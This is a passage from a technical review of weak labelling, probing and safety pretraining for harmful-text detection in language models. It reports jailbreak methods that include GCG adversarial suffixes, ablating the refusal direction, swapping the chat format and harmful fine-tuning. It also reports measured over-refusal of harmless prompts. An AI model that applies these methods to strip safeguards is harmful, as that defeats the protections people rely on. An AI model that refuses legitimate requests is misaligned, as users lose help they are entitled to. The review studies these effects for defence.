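Because the formula estimates accuracy from agreement, it overrates B and C and ranks A, the best labeller, as the worst. If the developer weights the votes by these estimates, B outvotes A and C together, so the combined labels are the same as B's. They are right 80% of the time, whereas A's labels are right 90% of the time.

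Fu and colleagues' method lets the developer specify which labellers depend on one another, and avoids using those labellers in the same group of three. With enough independent labellers, this solves the problem. But labellers of harmful text are often related, as HarmFormer is to GPT-4o, and even the two separate models that Maini and colleagues combined tended to miss the same pages. If three labellers all associate profanity with harm, their agreement would make their shared errors look correct.

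The derivation also assumes that each labeller is equally accurate on harmful and harmless texts, which is a poor assumption when harm is rare. Suppose 1% of texts are harmful, and three independent labellers each find half of them and wrongly flag 1% of the harmless texts. The formula would give each labeller an accuracy of about 99%, and a developer who applied that figure to both classes would believe each labeller finds nearly all the harmful texts. *Embroid* (2023), which uses the same method to improve language models' labels, assumes the developer knows how common each class is, and sets each class's share to one half for its datasets.

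Weighting the votes may not help much. In the example with independent mistakes, a weighted vote makes the same decisions as a simple majority and is right on 90.2% of texts, hardly better than A alone. According to Lang and colleagues, earlier experiments found that most methods of combining rules don't do significantly better than a majority vote once a classifier has been trained on the results.

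### When a student beats its labeller

A model trained on weak labels can become more accurate than the labeller. Random errors are the easiest case. If 30% of the labels in each set are wrong at random, the difference in means still points towards harm, and a probe using that difference would classify every text in the two-entry example correctly.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) with labels from smaller language models, whose errors are not random. They trained a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. Unlike in the filtering pipelines, the larger model learns from the smaller one, which resembles training a probe of a large language model on a small classifier's labels.

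They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − labeller) / (ceiling − labeller)

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on true labels. If the labeller scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the labeller and the ceiling. On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4-level student trained on a GPT-2-level model's labels typically recovered about half of the gap. On predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. Predicting preferences is arguably closer to judging harm, because both depend on human judgement of a text.

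The student was more accurate than its labeller partly because it didn't copy the weak labels exactly. Burns and colleagues note that a student trained on unlimited data should reproduce those labels perfectly and recover none of the performance gap. When the student was much larger than the labeller, its accuracy on true labels often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Adding a term to the training objective that reinforced the student's own confident predictions raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest difference in model size. The term helped less, or did harm, in some other settings.

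Linear probes followed broadly the same pattern. In an image experiment, AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, supplied the weak labels. A linear probe on a newer model's activations reached 64.2% when trained on those labels and 74.9% when trained on true ones. In the language experiments, a probe trained on true labels averaged 72%, or 78% if the researchers first fine-tuned the model on weak labels. The fine-tuning had made the true concept easier to read from the activations, so a developer might use many weak labels for fine-tuning and save a few careful ones for the probe.

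Lang and colleagues offer an explanation for when a student corrects its labeller. If the labeller gets a text wrong but most of its paraphrases right, a student that tends to give paraphrases the same label can't copy the mistake without also getting the correctly labelled paraphrases wrong. Training therefore pushes it towards the right answer. They call the underlying property *expansion* and prove a bound on the student's error that becomes tighter as expansion increases.

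They tested this on film reviews with a very crude labeller. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of a small pretrained text model. The table shows results on the reviews that the labeller labelled, using the student's worst result from five training runs.

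| True class | Measured expansion | Labeller's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the errors on negative reviews but, on balance, none on positive ones. The bound had predicted this difference. The student's representation matters too. A classifier that only counted individual words could reproduce the rule exactly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", but it would then have no basis for classifying reviews that contain neither word.

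By the same reasoning, label errors that correlate with profanity are dangerous for a probe because they are easy to copy. If profanity has its own direction in the activations, the probe can fit the labeller's mistakes by giving weight to that direction. The probe can even be less accurate than the labeller. In the example with four kinds of text, the labeller is right about 70% of texts. A probe that uses the tilted direction, with a threshold halfway between the two average scores, flags every profane text and no polite one. It agrees with the labeller on 80% of texts but is right about only 50%.

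Other theoretical work describes further ways a student can succeed or fail. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows that a student can learn a task's easy features from the labeller while drawing on its own pretraining for features the labeller can't capture. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) finds that, in a simplified model, labels barely better than guessing can still produce an accurate student, though under other conditions the student also ends up guessing. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) finds that, with plenty of data, the student corrects labels early in training and further training can undo the gain, much as Burns and colleagues observed.

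*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) relates the student's improvement to how much it disagrees with its labeller. Disagreement can be measured without true labels, but it isn't safe to use alone as a measure of improvement. The probe in the profanity example disagrees with its labeller on 20% of texts and performs worse as a result.

### Control tasks

A probe may also score well because it has memorised something irrelevant, even if every label is correct. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then made a *control task* by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat", for example, might be labelled a verb wherever it appeared. Nothing in ELMo's training would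 lead it to represent these invented categories, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

Testing on new sentences doesn't rule out this kind of memorisation, because most of the words also appear in the training sentences. Hewitt and Liang therefore subtract accuracy on the control task from accuracy on the real one, and call the difference *selectivity*. They compared linear probes with small neural networks that have one hidden layer:

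| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large neural network could have reached its score mostly by memorising words. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although the linear probe's 71.2% accuracy on random labels suggests that it also memorises a lot. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

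*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on a control task always comes from the probe. Its method, which prompts the model for the answer, scored 74.48% on a control task. That score would have made it the least selective method tested, but the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. Activations may contain information that helps a probe learn even random labels, so low selectivity suggests memorisation but doesn't prove it.

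Researchers can adapt the test to a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation from one run of a model into another will succeed. Copying succeeds more often at earlier positions in the model's reasoning, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they had learned more than position.

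The same method works for profanity. A researcher could shuffle the weak labels among the profane texts and, separately, among the polite ones, which would preserve the link between profanity and the label but remove any other. In the example with four kinds of text, a control probe would reach an AUROC of 0.80 on its shuffled labels, compared with 0.90 for the tilted probe on the original ones. Profanity alone could therefore account for three-quarters of the tilted probe's advantage over chance. An ordinary control task, which gives each text a random label, would not have revealed this, because the probe can detect profanity in the activations without memorising anything.

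## Pretraining with the label written into the text

A developer can give a model weak labels by writing them into its training text. The model learns to use the labels as it learns any other words, so the training objective doesn't have to change. It also learns from wrong labels in the same way as from correct ones.

### Conditional training

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues tested *conditional training*, which puts a marker in front of each passage to show whether an automatic scorer rated it acceptable. The unacceptable passages stay in the training data, but the model learns to associate them with a different marker. To get acceptable text from the finished model, a user puts the "acceptable" marker in front of the prompt. According to Maini and colleagues, models of about 100 million parameters trained this way produced less toxic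 text than fine-tuned ones.

Also in 2023, Prabhumoye and colleagues wrote more explicit labels into pretraining text. One version added a toxicity score to each passage, and another added an instruction describing how toxic the passage was.

### The harmfulness tag and Safe Beam Search

Maini and colleagues used a warning tag of this kind to train SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. The tag is a single special token, which the model learns to predict like any other token. They inserted it at random positions throughout every text that their classifiers had flagged as unsafe, rather than once at the start, and left unflagged text untagged. Tagging 5% of positions worked better than tagging 3% or 10%.

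*Safe Beam Search* uses these predictions when the model writes a reply. Ordinary beam search builds several partial replies in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each step. The safe version adds a filter:

1. Extend each partial reply with several likely next tokens.
2. For each extended reply, calculate the probability that the next token would be the tag.
3. Discard the half of the extended replies with the highest tag probabilities.
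4. From the rest, keep the replies that the model considers most probable overall.

Suppose a user asks for an email that will trick people into paying a fake customs fee. The extended reply "Your parcel is being held" might have a tag probability of 2%, and "I can't help with" might have one of 0.1%. If these are the only two candidates, the filter discards the first, even if the model assigns that reply a higher probability. But the filter always keeps half of the candidates, so if all are harmful, it still keeps a harmful one.

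The tag's probability is really a prediction of what the labeller would have done. In flagged text about one token in twenty is a tag, so a model that had learned the pattern perfectly would calculate

P(next token is the tag) = 0.05 × P(labeller flagged this text | text so far)

If the text so far made a flag 60% likely, the tag's probability would be 3%. The released SafeLM classifier often flags safety data sheets, so a model trained on its labels would learn to expect tags in those sheets.

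The text so far also includes earlier tags, which make most later ones easy to predict. The first tag in a flagged text appears after about 20 tokens on average. After that, the model can identify the text as flagged from that tag alone, so only the first few predictions in each text require it to connect the tag with harm.

The absence of tags is also evidence that a text was not flagged, because a flagged text has only a 0.6% chance of running for 100 tokens without a tag (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006). The tag's probability should therefore fall as the model writes a long reply without tags, even if the reply is harmful. A fixed threshold would become less sensitive as the reply grew. Safe Beam Search largely avoids this problem because it compares candidates of the same length.

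### Filtering, rewriting and tagging compared

Maini and colleagues measured safety by the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. After fine-tuning that included safety examples, all their models had rates near zero. They then fine-tuned the models again on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and repeated the test. Training on harmless data like this often makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The table shows the results for models without the tag.

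| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Raw text, with no filtering by severity score | 38.8% |
| Only text with a severity score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 text, plus rewritten versions of text scored 1–3 | 33.6% |
| As above, plus refusal dialogues made from text scored 4–5 | 25.1% |
| As above, plus articles that explain why the requests are harmful | 20.0% |

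Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. The researchers suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. A general loss of ability probably doesn't explain the result, because the raw and filtered models averaged 42.8% and 42.7% on standard benchmarks. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) also found, in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, that a model pretrained only on safe text was the least safe of their base models (models before any fine-tuning) under ordinary decoding. The two teams overlap and used much of the same data, so the second result isn't fully independent of the first.

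The improvements further down the table have more than one possible cause. The added dialogues show an assistant refusing harmful requests, which is the behaviour the test measures. The model may have become safer because it was trained on more refusals, not because it learned more about harm.

Filtering can also fail when the labels are correct. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of drugs and their effects, in which every label is correct by construction. Stating that a drug causes heart failure is acceptable, because a patient may need to know about side effects, but naming a drug to someone who wants to cause heart failure is harmful. They trained 135-million-parameter models on different versions of the data and measured how often each one gave harmful answers. In the first test, they wrote the opening of the reply themselves, and in the second,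 they fine-tuned the model on harmless data.

| Training data | Harmful answers when the opening is supplied | Harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning | Accuracy on safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% | n/a |
| Harmful statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% | n/a |
| All mentions of dangerous effects removed | near 0% | near 0% | 53.9% |
| Harmful statements removed, safety verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

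The model trained on all the data answered 73.5% of safe questions correctly. The first model was never trained on the harmful statements, but it could infer them by reversing the acceptable ones. Removing the acceptable ones as well prevented this but also removed much of the model's useful knowledge. Even perfect labels would not avoid this trade-off in a setting like this one, although it may be milder on the real web, where harmful instructions are often harder to infer from harmless facts.

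### Tagging in pretraining or in fine-tuning

With the tag added, SafeLM's attack success rate after mathematics training fell to about 8%. A standard model that saw the tag only during fine-tuning had a rate of about 30%. Maini and colleagues conclude that the tag needs to be present from pretraining onwards.

The 8% and 30% models seem to differ in more than when the tag was added. The 8% model was apparently also pretrained on the rewritten text, refusals and moral articles, whereas the 30% model had standard pretraining. Without tags, their rates were already 19 points apart, at 20.0% and 38.8%. Tagging in pretraining therefore reduced the rate by about 12 points, and tagging in fine-tuning by about 9. Pretraining still looks better, particularly as a proportion of the starting rate, but most of the 22-point gap probably comes from the other data. The 8% model was also fine-tuned on some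 tagged examples, so its reduction reflects tagging at both stages.

Li and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with a different kind of label. They object that a randomly placed tag may come before the harmful passage it should mark. They instead used a small safety classifier to label each segment of about 100 words "safe" or "unsafe", and put the label after the segment in the training text. An unsafe label also includes the type of harm and is followed by the end-of-text token, which teaches the model to stop writing. They compared two 1.7-billion-parameter models, one trained with the labels in both pretraining and fine-tuning and the other with the labels only in fine-tuning.

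The model with verdicts in both stages recognised 91% of unsafe replies, compared with 80% for the model with verdicts only in fine-tuning. Its precision was slightly lower, at 95% against 98%. It was also less likely to stop giving verdicts when the researchers fine-tuned it on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Since both models had verdicts in fine-tuning, this comparison is better evidence that labels in pretraining have a separate effect. However, the gap in recognising unsafe replies shrank as the models got larger, up to 4 billion parameters.

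The protection also depends on who controls the model. In the main tests, the researchers mixed a few safety examples into the attacker's fine-tuning data and started each reply with the token that opens a verdict. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could do both, but it couldn't enforce either after releasing the weights. Without these measures, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 21% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 80% after harmful fine-tuning.

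### Reflections in place of tags

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder and colleagues replaced the tag with a short first-person comment that responds to the document in the voice of the assistant the developers want the model to become. They gave a 35-billion-parameter model a *constitution*, a list of 35 principles on subjects such as honesty, privacy and harm, and had it write a comment of about 53 tokens for each selected document. They pretrained their main models, which have 3 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens.

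The researchers selected every document with a severity score of 3 or more, plus a random sample of lower-scoring documents with the same total number of tokens. Together these make up about a tenth of all documents. Each comment appears at a random point and discusses only the text before it. The model can't use the comment to predict the rest of the document, so the comment doesn't reveal the label in advance the way an early tag does.

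A false positive does less damage with comments than with a tag, which would label a harmless document as unsafe. If the classifier flags source code, the model that writes the comments can make a brief remark about the code. Harmful documents that the classifier misses still usually get no comment.

They compared several versions with a model trained on the same documents without comments. After the same fine-tuning, the model trained with comments throughout pretraining chose the option that fitted the constitution on 66.7% of four-choice questions, compared with 55.2% for the model without comments. On two-choice dilemmas that the comments were not designed to address, it picked a risky action 18 percentage points less often. A third model, trained with comments only in the final phase of pretraining, showed no such gain on the dilemmas. However, it resisted *jailbreaks*, prompts designed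 to get around a model's refusals, at least as well as the model trained with comments throughout.

The gain on the dilemmas depends on scale and fine-tuning. It was only 2 points for 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Before fine-tuning, the larger models scored 52.1% and 49.3% on the constitution questions, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

In the five smaller models, changing the fine-tuning answers affected jailbreaks far more than changing the pretraining text did. Minder and colleagues rewrote the answers in a standard fine-tuning set in the voice of the same assistant. The models' average attack success rates ranged from 14% to 19% with the rewritten answers and from 35% to 44% with the original ones.

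### The filtered model and the choice of documents

Minder and colleagues also trained filtered models, excluding the flagged documents from the training loss. The smaller filtered model scored 30% on the constitution questions, where guessing would score 25%. The model of the same size trained without filtering or comments scored 26%, and the one with comments throughout scored 37%. All the models with comments also resisted jailbreaks better than the filtered model.

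This comparison is a weak test of filtering. Based on the audit of the SafeLM classifier, at least 62% of the ignored documents weren't harmful. The filtered model also learned from any harmful documents the classifier missed. The comparison therefore gives little indication of whether a more accurate filter would do better or worse.

The same problem affects another experiment, in which the researchers commented on only the flagged documents or only the unflagged ones. Both versions did worse than the full method on the constitution questions and on jailbreaks. This is weak evidence that a model needs to see the assistant respond to both harmful and harmless text, because most of the flagged documents were harmless too, so the flagged-only version mainly contained comments on harmless text. Each version also presumably had about half as many comments, which alone could explain the worse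 results.

Other variations suggest that the wording of the comments matters. Models trained with third-person comments or plain summaries scored about the same on the constitution questions as the model without comments, but they resisted jailbreaks slightly better, even though a summary expresses no view about harm. The gain on the constitution questions also disappeared when the model learned to write the comments but not to predict the flagged documents.

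### Refusing harmless requests

A model can get a low attack success rate by refusing too much. Maini and colleagues tested for this with 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. They report that safety pretraining didn't seem to make their model less helpful, although their introduction mentions "modest impacts" from excessive refusal. Minder and colleagues found that SafeLM refused an average of 33.2% of harmless prompts across two other test sets, while their own models of the same size refused between 13.6% and 17.2%.

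The two findings are compatible. Maini and colleagues compared SafeLM with a standard model that had nearly the same fine-tuning, so any excessive refusal caused by the fine-tuning would have appeared in both. Minder and colleagues compared SafeLM with models that had different fine-tuning. When they applied their own fine-tuning to the pretrained SafeLM, it refused only 17.3% of the harmless prompts, so the tags and rewritten text in pretraining probably aren't the main cause of the excessive refusal. But this version was also easier to jailbreak, so some of the released model's safety seems to come from the same fine-tuning that makes it refuse too much.

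Sam and colleagues found that the effect of introducing the safety data earlier in pretraining depended on the decoding method. Under normal decoding, earlier introduction made a model slightly more willing to answer ordinary requests. With Safe Beam Search, it made the model refuse slightly more often, but the answers it gave were more helpful.

### Whether the label changes the activations

Maini and colleagues intended the tag to give the model distinct internal representations of safe and unsafe text. Their evidence is a lower attack success rate, which measures behaviour. A model could refuse more requests without representing harm any differently, for instance by learning to refuse requests that resemble those refused in its training data.

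Sam and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on safe text and introduced the safety data, with or without tags, at the start, after 20% of pretraining or after 60%. Another model saw only safe text. They then trained linear probes on the models' activations to distinguish web pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored as safe from those it had scored as unsafe. The probes had the highest AUROC for the model that had seen tags from the start. Without tags, introducing the safety data earlier made only a slight difference to the AUROC.

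This is evidence that tags change the representations, but the result in the final layer is almost guaranteed. A language model scores each possible next token by projecting the final activation onto a vector for that token, so its output layer already works like a linear probe for the tag. A model that has learned to predict the tag must have made the label linearly readable in the final layer. The researchers found similar but weaker patterns in the first layer and in the 13th, near the middle of the network. These are more informative, because the label doesn't have to be linearly readable so early.

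The probe's labels also come from GPT-4o-mini, whose scores were the reference for the classifiers that placed the tags. As in the profanity example, shared labelling errors can raise a probe's AUROC, so a higher AUROC could mean that the model represents harm more clearly or only that it has learned to imitate GPT-4o-mini.

A model that starts training on tagged text earlier also trains on more of it, so timing isn't the only difference between the models. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that more safety data didn't consistently make their models safer. That is a reasonable answer for the safety results, but separation in the probes improved steadily with an earlier start, so the amount of tagged text could explain that pattern.

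Better separation didn't always come with safer behaviour:

| Measure | Best time to introduce the safety data |
|---|---|
| Separation of safe and unsafe pages by a linear probe | From the start |
| Safety with Safe Beam Search | From the start |
| Safety with ordinary decoding | After 20–60% of pretraining |
| Safety with ordinary decoding, after mathematics training | After about 20% |
| Resistance to optimised jailbreaks with Safe Beam Search | After 20–60% |

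The optimised jailbreaks in the last row come from GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of characters an attacker can add to a harmful request to make a model comply. Safe Beam Search uses the tag's probability, so it makes sense that it usually works best when the label is easiest to read. Under ordinary decoding, the model can represent the label clearly without using it to decide whether to refuse.

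### Removing the refusal direction

In one test, Minder and colleagues calculated, for each model, the difference between the mean activations at the last token of 128 harmful requests and of 128 harmless ones. Earlier research had found that the resulting direction controls whether a chat model refuses. Minder and colleagues then changed the model's weights so that its layers could no longer write anything along this direction. They didn't measure how well their models separate harmful from harmless text.

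All the models became easy to jailbreak, and those trained with comments lost the most robustness. The researchers suggest the *alignment paradox*, proposed by West and Aydin in 2025, as a possible explanation. If training gives a model a more distinct representation of harmful behaviour, an attacker can find that representation more easily and remove it.

A simpler explanation is that the models with comments lost the most resistance because they had the most before the change. They also lost the most in a second test, in which the researchers left the weights alone and replaced the usual chat format with a plain script of questions and answers. Changing only the format doesn't require finding a representation of harm, so a sharper representation can't easily explain that loss. The refusals may simply have depended on the format in which the models had learned them. Researchers could test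 the paradox by measuring how cleanly each model separates the two kinds of request before the change, and checking whether the models with the best separation lose the most.

The models' choices on the constitution questions were harder to disrupt. After the researchers removed the refusal direction, the models that saw comments throughout pretraining still did better on these questions than the others and still chose risky actions less often in the dilemmas. So what they learned about these choices from the comments can't depend entirely on the direction that controls refusal.

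## Directions for toxicity and harm in trained models

Developers can change how a model represents harm without labelling the text, by changing how much harmful text it is trained on. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on different amounts of toxic text. They argue that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress afterwards.

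### Entanglement in a toy model

A language model represents more concepts than its activations have entries, so the directions for different concepts can't all be at right angles to one another. Researchers call this overlap *superposition*. It causes problems for steering. If the toxicity direction lies close to the direction for informal speech, for example, subtracting toxicity also removes some informality. Li and colleagues define the *entanglement* of a feature *i* as its largest overlap with any other feature *j*:

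*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|

Each *v* is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. A feature's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others, 0.5 if the nearest one is 60 degrees away, and 1 if the nearest one lies on the same line.

The researchers generated artificial text from three sources, each of which cycles through the same four symbols in its own way. Each source produces four distinct sequences, giving 12 features in total. They trained a tiny transformer, the type of network used in language models, whose activations have only four entries. With 12 directions in four dimensions, at least one feature must have an entanglement of 0.43 or more, however they are arranged. When one source supplied little of the training text, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply towards the average for the other features.

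By analogy, toxicity may be entangled with other features in a model trained on filtered text, because it is rare there. The analogy is loose, because a real model can learn about toxicity from related text, such as arguments in novels, whereas the toy sources share only their symbols.

### Adding 4chan to the training text

Li and colleagues then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added posts from 4chan in steps of 5%, up to 25%. They trained two models on each mixture, using between 20.1 and 25.7 billion tokens.

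Each linear probe classified 8,960 ToxiGen statements as toxic or not, using the output of one of Olmo-1B's 384 *attention heads*, the components that combine information from different tokens. Human ratings provided the labels. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the model trained on none. More heads also reached high accuracy in the 4chan model, which helps with steering because the steering method uses only the best heads.

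A one-point gain is small, and some of it could come from extra training, since the 25% model was trained on about 28% more text in total. The researchers measured entanglement only in the toy model. Probe accuracy doesn't measure it, because a direction can classify texts well and still overlap with other directions. The side effects of steering are a more direct test of entanglement.

*Inference-time intervention* is steering applied to attention heads. The researchers chose 30 heads and shifted each one's output along its toxicity direction, away from toxic text, as the model generated text. They had the models continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished texts designed to elicit toxic continuations. Perspective scored the continuations from 0 to 100. The table also gives each model's loss on ordinary web text, which rises as its predictions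 get worse.

| 4chan share | Steering | ToxiGen toxicity | Real Toxicity Prompts toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

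Without steering, the model trained partly on 4chan text was more toxic than the C4 model on both tests, but with weak steering it was less toxic on both, at almost the same loss. Of the proportions of 4chan text tested, 10% worked best. Above that, toxicity under steering rose again but stayed below that of the C4 model.

The advantage is less clear with stronger steering. Medium and strong steering raise the loss more in the 10% model than in the C4 model, which we wouldn't expect from lower entanglement. A fairer comparison uses settings with similar side effects, such as medium steering of the 10% model (loss 2.85) and strong steering of the C4 model (2.88). The 10% model is then much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3). The probes were trained on ToxiGen, which may explain part of this difference. Strong steering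 raises the 10% model's loss so much that it gives the correct next token only about half as much probability as before, so some of its very low toxicity may come from incoherent text.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't use the probes, provides better evidence that the 4chan text helped. DPO fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse replies. After DPO, the C4 model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and 29.7 on Real Toxicity Prompts, while the 10% model scored 27.5 and 13.0, with almost the same loss. The differences were much smaller after ordinary fine-tuning on example replies. In a test with GCG jailbreaks, strong steering reduced the attack success rate to 46% for the C4 model and 38.5% for the 10% model, but with only 200 requests this difference could be due to chance.

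### What "toxic" means in the experiment

Li and colleagues label toxicity differently at each stage. They count training text as toxic if it comes from 4chan, train the probes on human ratings, and score the output with Perspective. The label for the training text is the weakest because it applies to a whole website. Some 4chan posts are presumably harmless, and C4 still contains some toxic pages.

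4chan also differs from C4 in its slang, subjects and conversational form. The experiment therefore shows the effect of adding 4chan data, which may not be the effect of adding toxicity. Adding the same number of harmless posts from another forum would help separate these effects and control for the extra training.

The models' toxicity directions may partly track mentions of social groups. The researchers trained further probes on Jigsaw comments and listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic items for the C4 model and 11 for the model with 25% 4chan data, but the first list includes "Gay" and the second includes "Jews". The output scores could have a similar bias, so *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which also steers models away from toxicity, uses classifier scores only to compare methods. ToxiGen's toxic prompts are about minority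 groups, so a model could lower its score partly by mentioning those groups less often.

### Harm directions through training

Other researchers study harm directions in models that are already trained. They can't vary the training data, but for Olmo 3, a newer open model, they can examine *checkpoints*, copies saved at different points in training. In 2026, researchers compared 39 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter version. They took harmful prompts in seven categories, such as financial crime and hate speech, from the BeaverTails dataset, and harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. For each category, they used the difference in means at layer 15 as the direction.

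On new prompts from the same two datasets, the directions had a very high AUROC even at the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. A network with random weights still turns different words into different vectors, so a direction can separate two datasets by their vocabulary. When a language model reworded the test prompts, AUROC at early checkpoints fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories, but stayed near its maximum for violence and privacy. When the researchers used harmless prompts made by editing the harmful ones and keeping their structure, AUROC began near chance and rose during training, which is more plausible.

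A high AUROC on prompts from two different datasets is weak evidence that a model represents harm. Testing an untrained copy of the model is a useful check, since anything a probe can detect in it comes from the texts rather than from training.

The directions for the seven categories were related but stayed distinct. Those for violence and non-violent crime stayed fairly close to a direction for harm in general, while the one for privacy violations stayed farthest from it. The directions changed most between the end of pretraining and the first stage of fine-tuning.

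### One direction for 55 kinds of harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) found a simpler structure in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams and racial hate, using ten harmful prompts from that category and ten harmless prompts from Alpaca. They then used singular value decomposition to find the single direction that best accounts for the 55 probe directions in each layer. In all but one layer, this direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among them. They conclude that the model's representation of harm is close to one-dimensional.

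The harmless prompts may explain some of this. If all 55 probes used the same ten Alpaca prompts, as the description suggests, every probe would learn whatever distinguishes those ten from other text, and the shared direction would partly represent that difference. Consistent with this, nine of the ten words with the highest probe scores for weapons were also in the top ten for data theft, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the".

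The probes also generalised poorly. Their accuracy averaged 90% on held-out data from the original datasets, but only 65% when the researchers combined them and tested them on different harmful requests and school mathematics problems. Guessing would score 50%, and these two kinds of text should be easy to tell apart.

In another test, Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probes were still 87% accurate on average. The prompts can therefore be separated along more than one direction, even if the original probes' directions were all nearly the same.

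### When the best probe isn't the best-separated direction

A model can also separate two classes well along one direction and poorly along another. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) compared four small chat models on two sets of social media posts. The first, from X-Sensitive, had 200 posts labelled as self-harm and 200 with no sensitive content. The second, from SH-Detection, had 300 posts labelled as self-harm and 300 from its other categories.

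The researchers trained a probe at every layer. They also calculated the difference-in-means direction and used *Cohen's d* to measure how far apart the two classes were along it. Cohen's d is the gap between the class averages divided by the typical spread within a class. The table shows both measures at the layer with the best probe.

| Model | X-Sensitive AUROC | X-Sensitive *d* | SH-Detection AUROC | SH-Detection *d* |
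|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 2.03 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.81 | 1.26 | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.80 | 1.14 | 0.97 | 2.08 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 1.18 |

Gemma has the best probe on X-Sensitive and nearly the best on SH-Detection, but the lowest *d* on both. If its scores along the difference-in-means direction followed a bell curve, a *d* of 1.18 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.80, well below the probe's 0.97.

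Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros suggest that Gemma spreads the information over many dimensions instead of concentrating it in one direction. But a linear probe also scores every text along one direction, *w*, so Gemma does have a direction that separates the classes well, though it differs from the difference in means. The two directions can differ when some entries of the activation vary widely for reasons unrelated to self-harm. Those entries add noise to the difference-in-means score, while a trained probe can learn to ignore or offset them. But random errors in weak labels may change the trained probe's direction, whereas the difference in means keeps its direction.

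The directions also differed between early and late layers of the same model. Those from the first and last thirds of the network had a cosine similarity between 0.14 and 0.38, so a researcher who found a self-harm direction in an early layer couldn't reliably use it in a late one.

AUROC depended more on the dataset than on the model. Each model scored 0.14 to 0.22 higher on SH-Detection than on X-Sensitive, where some of the language is figurative. On X-Sensitive, the probes missed posts labelled as self-harm that used metaphors or discussed news and legal cases. Their false alarms were mostly mental health campaigns, posts with content warnings and descriptions of someone else's crisis. Text classifiers make largely the same mistakes when they confuse harm with text about harm. The labels may contribute to these errors, since a news post can be labelled as self-harm in this dataset while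 a campaign post isn't.

### Whether the model uses the direction

A probe can be accurate because it detects something that the model computes but doesn't use for the behaviour in question. For example, an activation may encode that a request contains the word "weapon". A probe could use that to identify harmful requests even if the model's refusals depend on something else.

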